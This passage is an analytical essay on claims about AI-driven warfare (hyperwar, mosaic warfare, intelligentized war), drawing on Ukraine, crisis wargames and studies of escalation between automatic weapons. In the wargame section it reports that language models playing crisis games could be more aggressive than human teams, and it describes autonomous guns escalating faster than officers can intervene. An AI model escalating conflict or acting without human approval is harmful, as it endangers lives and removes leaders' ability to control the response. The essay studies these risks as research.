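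They illustrate hyperwar with an imaginary battle in May 2027. Software on an American destroyer detects a cyberattack, infers that a physical attack will follow, and warns the crew. The captain, wearing an augmented-reality headset, releases a swarm of defensive drones with a sweep of his hand. The drones then fight the incoming swarm by themselves, and the battle is over in minutes. This largely fits Canning's slogan of letting machines target machines, but hyperwar can still kill people: some attackers get through, and a blast at the waterline kills several of the crew.

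"Mosaic warfare" is about what a force consists of. *DARPA Tiles Together a Vision of Mosaic Warfare* (Magnuson, 2018) describes a commander choosing from a list of crewed and uncrewed systems and combining them for a particular battle, as an artist combines tiles. Many of the systems would be cheap enough to lose. In one example, a drone or ground robot spots an enemy tank and sends its position to a launcher in the rear, which destroys the tank. Burns, a former DARPA official who helped coin the term, did not aim to spare the tank's crew; he said that this way of fighting "makes us more lethal and a lot more survivable".

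Dan Patt, who coined the term with Burns, argues that such a force is also harder to disable. Suppose five aircraft each carry a sensor, a decision-maker and a weapon. If each aircraft can use only its own, there are five ways to complete an attack. If any sensor can send data to any decision-maker, and any decision-maker can fire any weapon, there are 5 × 5 × 5, or 125. After losing one sensor, the separate aircraft have four ways left and the network has 100. The comparison overstates the network's advantage, because the network still has only five weapons and depends on radio links that an enemy can jam.

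DARPA (2017) expected the armed forces to buy these "tiles" continuously instead of spending decades on a single design. In a later study for the agency, the American research organisation RAND called the approach "radically different" from current practice.

Chinese writers make the broadest claim. NIDS, the Japanese defence ministry's research institute, dates the phrase "intelligent warfare" (also called "intelligentized" war) in Chinese publications to about 2017. It quotes Li Minghai of China's National Defense University, who defines it as integrated warfare with intelligent weapons and a matching strategy, on land, at sea, in the air, in space, and in the electromagnetic, cyber and "intellectual" domains.

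This definition is compatible with the other claims about technology. Li also expects uncrewed systems to shorten the decision cycle, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *A Smarter Battlefield?*. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, compares hyperwar with the Chinese idea of a battlefield "singularity", the point at which combat becomes too fast for humans to control.

It is less clear how far the Chinese armed forces have adopted these ideas. China's 2019 defence white paper, which the Sun Journal quotes, placed intelligent warfare "on the horizon". Bassler and Noon (2021), in *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*, found that the military had not yet adopted a definition of it and that the theorists' writings were not authoritative. Zhao and Su (2024), in *Dominating the Battlefield*, later explained the advantages of "unmanned intelligent combat forces"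 in a series for Chinese naval personnel.

### What would confirm each claim

| Claim | What is supposed to change | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Disarming | The purpose of an attack | Fewer deaths for each objective gained |
| Hyperwar | The speed of decisions | Machines make most decisions in a battle, too fast for people to take part |
| Mosaic warfare | The makeup of forces | Cheap, interchangeable and mostly uncrewed systems do most of the fighting |
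| Intelligentized war | The whole character of war | Machines alone settle who wins |

An army of cheap drones could pass the mosaic test even if operators approved every shot and aimed most of them at soldiers. A slow siege would pass only Canning's test if operators disabled the enemy's guns one by one and let the gunners go.

The test in the last row is stricter than Li's definition, which doesn't require machines to win by themselves. But without a test of this kind, any war that used enough computers would count as intelligentized.

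### The wars of 2022 to 2026

The war in Ukraine has been too deadly to count as a war of disarmament. Seth Jones and Riley McCabe of CSIS estimated in January 2026 that Russia had suffered nearly 1.2 million casualties, including as many as 325,000 dead, and Ukraine between 500,000 and 600,000. By their figures, Russia had about 415,000 soldiers killed or wounded in 2025 while taking about 4,800 square kilometres, or roughly 86 casualties per square kilometre. These figures are estimates, but no plausible correction would change the conclusion.

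By most accounts, drones now cause more casualties at the front in Ukraine than artillery does. United Nations monitors counted 577 civilians killed there by short-range drones in 2025, more than twice as many as in 2024.

This counts against the hope that armies will start sparing people once they have machines to send instead of soldiers. It doesn't refute Canning's proposal, because neither side has tried it. Most of these drones have operators, who deliberately aim many of them at people. Drones are now cheap enough to use for hunting a single man across a field. Keating (2026) reports in *How AI could make wars go nuclear* that the United States used AI systems widely in its bombing campaign in the 2026 war with Iran, and one strike in that war killed Iran's supreme leader.

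Air defence fits Canning's purpose much better, because a Shahed has nobody aboard and shooting one down may save people on the ground.

Single engagements have become faster, but the war in Ukraine as a whole has been slow. An engagement may leave only seconds to act, as it did for ships in the Red Sea. Computers also find targets faster than before. Keating reports that the American targeting system Maven has passed dozens of possible Russian targets to Ukraine each day. Yet people still choose most targets. In their main offensives since early 2024, Russian troops have advanced on average by less than 100 metres a day, partly because both sides have drones watching for any large movement.

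Allen and Husain's critics would add that war depends on more than speed. *Automation and the Future of Command and Control* quotes the US Marine Corps' doctrine that "a military decision is not merely a mathematical computation". Software that picks a gun's next target in a millisecond doesn't help a general decide whether a town is worth taking.

Mosaic warfare has the best evidence of the four. In 2018 Burns gave the example of a drone spotting a tank for a distant launcher. He said this "should be something very doable", but American forces couldn't yet do it. Ukrainian forces now do it routinely, using a system for coordinating artillery that Keating says they nicknamed "Uber for artillery". But infantry still have to hold the ground, and the drones need crews.

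No machine has settled the outcome of a war, or even of a major battle, by itself. The closest case was a small action in July 2025, when a Ukrainian assault brigade claimed to have captured a Russian position and its surviving defenders using only flying drones and ground robots. People controlled the machines remotely. The Russians surrendered after the robots attacked them with explosives, so this was an ordinary victory by force, except that the attackers had nobody at risk.

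### Historians and political scientists who see continuity

Laird writes in *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020) that history gives reason to doubt the many predictions that a technology will revolutionise war, with nuclear weapons as the exception. The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued this in detail in *Back in the Trenches* (2023). He compared the war in Ukraine with the world wars and found that heavy tank losses, for instance, were not new. Germany lost more tanks in 1943 than it had owned at the start of that year, and nobody concluded that the tank was obsolete. For Biddle, how well troops use cover, spread out and combine their weapons still explains more than the weapons themselves do.

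Antonio Calcara and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (2022), based on the fighting in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh. They describe air warfare as a long competition between hiding and finding. Drones were most successful against forces that lacked good air defences or used them badly.

Both studies appeared before small drones became the main cause of death at the front in Ukraine, so their evidence on how much damage drones do is out of date, but their explanation has held up better. Soldiers in Ukraine have responded with nets, jammers, deeper dugouts and smaller groups, much as soldiers in the First World War dug in and spread out in response to artillery. The makeup of forces has changed a great deal since 2022, but attrition, concealment and the need to hold ground remain.

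### Whether an enemy who loses his machines will stop

Destroying weapons without killing people serves Canning's purpose only if the loss brings the enemy closer to giving up, or at least stops him from doing something important.

Destroying a country's weapons often won't force it to stop fighting if the weapons are cheap. At the rate of the first seven months of 2026, Russia would launch about 71,000 Shahed-type drones in a year. At commonly quoted prices, they would cost $1.4 billion to $3.6 billion, though newer jet-powered models may cost more. Russia spends well over $100 billion a year on its armed forces.

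Shooting these drones down doesn't even add to Russia's costs, because each one flies only once. Russia loses a Shahed whether it hits a power station or a Ukrainian interceptor hits it first. In Canning's terms, the defender has stopped an arrow that had already been shot, and the archer still has his bow. Good air defence doesn't disarm Russia, though it may persuade Russia that the attacks are pointless.

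Destroying expensive weapons can achieve more. Ukraine began the war with almost no navy, but used missiles and remotely steered boats to sink or damage a large part of Russia's Black Sea Fleet. Russia moved most of its important ships away from Crimea, and Ukraine reopened a shipping route for its grain. The attacks killed Russian sailors, but far fewer people than the battles for most Ukrainian towns. This is probably the best recent example of what Canning hoped for, because the ships were hard to replace and Ukraine clearly benefited from their loss, although the war on land continued.

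On land, losing machines can even put more people in danger. Russia lost thousands of tanks and other armoured vehicles, the kind of weapons Canning wanted to destroy. By 2025 it was often sending infantry forward on foot or on motorcycles, partly because armour had become scarce and was easy for drones to find.

A government fighting for something it considers vital is likely to use people once it runs out of machines. Its opponent must then decide whether to attack those people. In such a war, the battle between machines comes before the killing instead of replacing it, as in Allen and Husain's story, where the attackers reach the crew after getting past the defensive drones. If the dispute is minor, a government may prefer to stop when its machines are gone. Canning's paradigm therefore seems better suited to limited wars than to wars of survival.

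### When two automatic defences meet

Suppose two rival navies each send an uncrewed patrol boat into a strait, and each boat has an automatic gun that may fire at anything that fires at it. A fault makes one gun shoot. The other boat fires back two seconds later, and they keep trading shots at two-second intervals. If an officer needs 15 seconds to understand what is happening and order a ceasefire, the guns will have fired seven more times before the order is given, and other ships may have joined in.

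Both boats could obey the materiel-only rule throughout, since each is attacking an uncrewed weapon that is shooting at it. The rule limits what the machines may attack but does not affect whether they start a battle that neither government wants.

Scharre compares this danger to the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs reacted to one another and the Dow Jones index lost nearly 9% within minutes. It recovered most of the loss in less than an hour. An exchange can suspend trading and cancel some of the worst trades, but no higher authority can stop two navies from shooting or undo the sinking of a ship.

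Laird describes slower routes to the same result. A government that fears losing at machine speed may strike first. If one side eases its attacks to signal that it wants to talk, the other side's machines may treat the pause as an opening and attack harder.

Another of Laird's examples is especially awkward for a campaign against weapons. He imagines NATO using swarms of autonomous weapons against Russian air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad to help expel an invasion force from the Baltic states. Russia's nuclear forces rely on some of the same networks, so Moscow might think NATO was preparing to disarm it completely and consider using nuclear weapons while it still could. Radars are among the best targets for Canning's machine, but losing one might frighten a nuclear power more than losing a company of infantry would.

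### What the wargames found

RAND tested some of these ideas in a wargame for its report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). The players commanded forces with AI and autonomous systems, and signaled resolve by changing how much the systems did alone. The speed of the systems then led to escalation that nobody had intended. The researchers also concluded that crewed forces may deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones, and that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to de-escalate.

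Choosing the settings is like throwing the steering wheel out of the window in a game of chicken. The threat is believable and dangerous for the same reason: the driver can no longer change his mind. But RAND called its report exploratory and recommended more wargames. A single wargame can show that this kind of escalation is possible, but not how likely it is, and the designers of this one had to decide in advance how the imaginary machines would behave.

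A larger experiment looked at what people do after a machine makes a mistake. For *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) divided 214 national security experts into 48 teams that advised a fictional US president. In the scenario, set in 2026, a carrier group near the Taiwan Strait faced a crowd of small Chinese militia vessels. The president's priorities were, in order, to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships, and avoid escalating the crisis.

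In the first move, each team recommended rules for using a new AI weapon. The researchers randomly varied whether they described the weapon to the teams as accurate or inaccurate and its crew as having a lot of training or little. In the second move, the president had used the weapon regardless of the team's advice, and a misfire had caused casualties among the Chinese militia. The teams then had to respond to a China that wanted either to escalate or to keep things as they were.

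The weapon's accuracy and the crew's training had no significant effect on what the teams chose, but China's behaviour did. Of the teams that had taken calming steps in the first move, about 65% still took aggressive ones in the second, although with so few teams the true figure could be from 50% to 78%. If real officials behave similarly, better engineering might prevent some accidents but wouldn't make leaders much more careful about the rules for using a weapon.

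However, the misfire was scripted, so the experiment couldn't measure how often a machine would cause a crisis. The teams represented the country whose weapon had misfired, so it also didn't measure how angry the victims would be. The sample leaned towards American views.

Keating played the Chinese side in a similar game at Stanford's Hoover Institution in late 2025. His team advised China's president on a system that could coordinate the defences of all China's ships in the area and had been 95% accurate in tests. Every group required a person's approval before the system fired. The system still malfunctioned and killed Americans, and the two countries came close to war. The script again dictated the accident, so it doesn't show that human approval is useless. The more informative result is that every group wanted to keep that approval, however dangerous the crisis became.

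CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes randomised crisis games, held in early 2023, in which the balance of AI capabilities between the two sides seemed unlikely to affect how much risk of escalation the players perceived. This finding is more reassuring, but players may fail to perceive a real risk, and the games weren't about two automatic guns shooting at each other.

Researchers have also let chatbots play. Lamparth and colleagues found that language models up to GPT-4o, now well outdated, resembled the human teams overall but could be more aggressive. They also found that telling the models to play "strict pacifists" or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference. In League and Dawson (2026), *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, two nuclear-armed states run by AI players at first avoided war, which surprised their designers. League and Dawson conclude that nobody yet knows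 where AI escalation comes from. These results matter if leaders take advice from chatbots, but they don't predict how a ship's gun will behave, because it follows much narrower rules.

### Whether lost drones go unanswered

Some scholars think that uncrewed systems make crises safer, because a government that loses a machine has no deaths to avenge. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. President Trump approved air strikes in response but called them off, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would not be proportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. It would have been much harder for him to justify calling off the strikes if a pilot had died.

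Erik Lin-Greenberg tested the idea in *Wargame of Drones* (2022), which used experimental games with security professionals. Players responded less forcefully to losing a drone than to losing a crewed aircraft. This fits RAND's finding about deterrence. Crewed forces may deter better because killing their crews would require a response.

An exchange of missiles can stay limited in a similar way. Iran gave warning before it fired missiles at Al Udeid air base in June 2025, the defenders intercepted nearly all of them, and nobody died. A ceasefire followed within about a day. Both governments had apparently wanted to stop fighting, and the lack of deaths made that easier.

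This view is persuasive as long as the thing destroyed has nobody in it and people decide how to respond. Canning's rule guarantees neither condition, and it would let a machine sink a crewed ship. The restraint of 2019 came from a president who had hours to think about what a drone was worth. An automatic system that returned fire at once would have denied him that choice. A government could keep the benefit by letting its machines shoot down whatever is attacking them but requiring a person to approve any attack on the ship or base that sent it.

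Horowitz also doubts that states will hand over such decisions lightly. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), which is mainly about nuclear weapons, he points out that leaders dislike limiting their own options and that militaries want systems that work. He acknowledges that there is too little evidence to settle the matter. But the players in RAND's game gave their machines more freedom in order to look determined, so this reluctance may weaken in a crisis.

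Governments could agree on some precautions beforehand. Horowitz suggests an "Autonomous Incidents Agreement", modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which countries would share information about the autonomous systems they deploy. Breaking Defense (2024) reports that Tom Shugart, a retired American submarine commander, found that some existing rules cover only ships and aircraft with crews. His options ranged from a US statement on new norms to extensive negotiations with China. Even a modest agreement on how an uncrewed boat should identify itself, and how close it may come to a warship, would reduce the risk of two automatic guns firing on each other.
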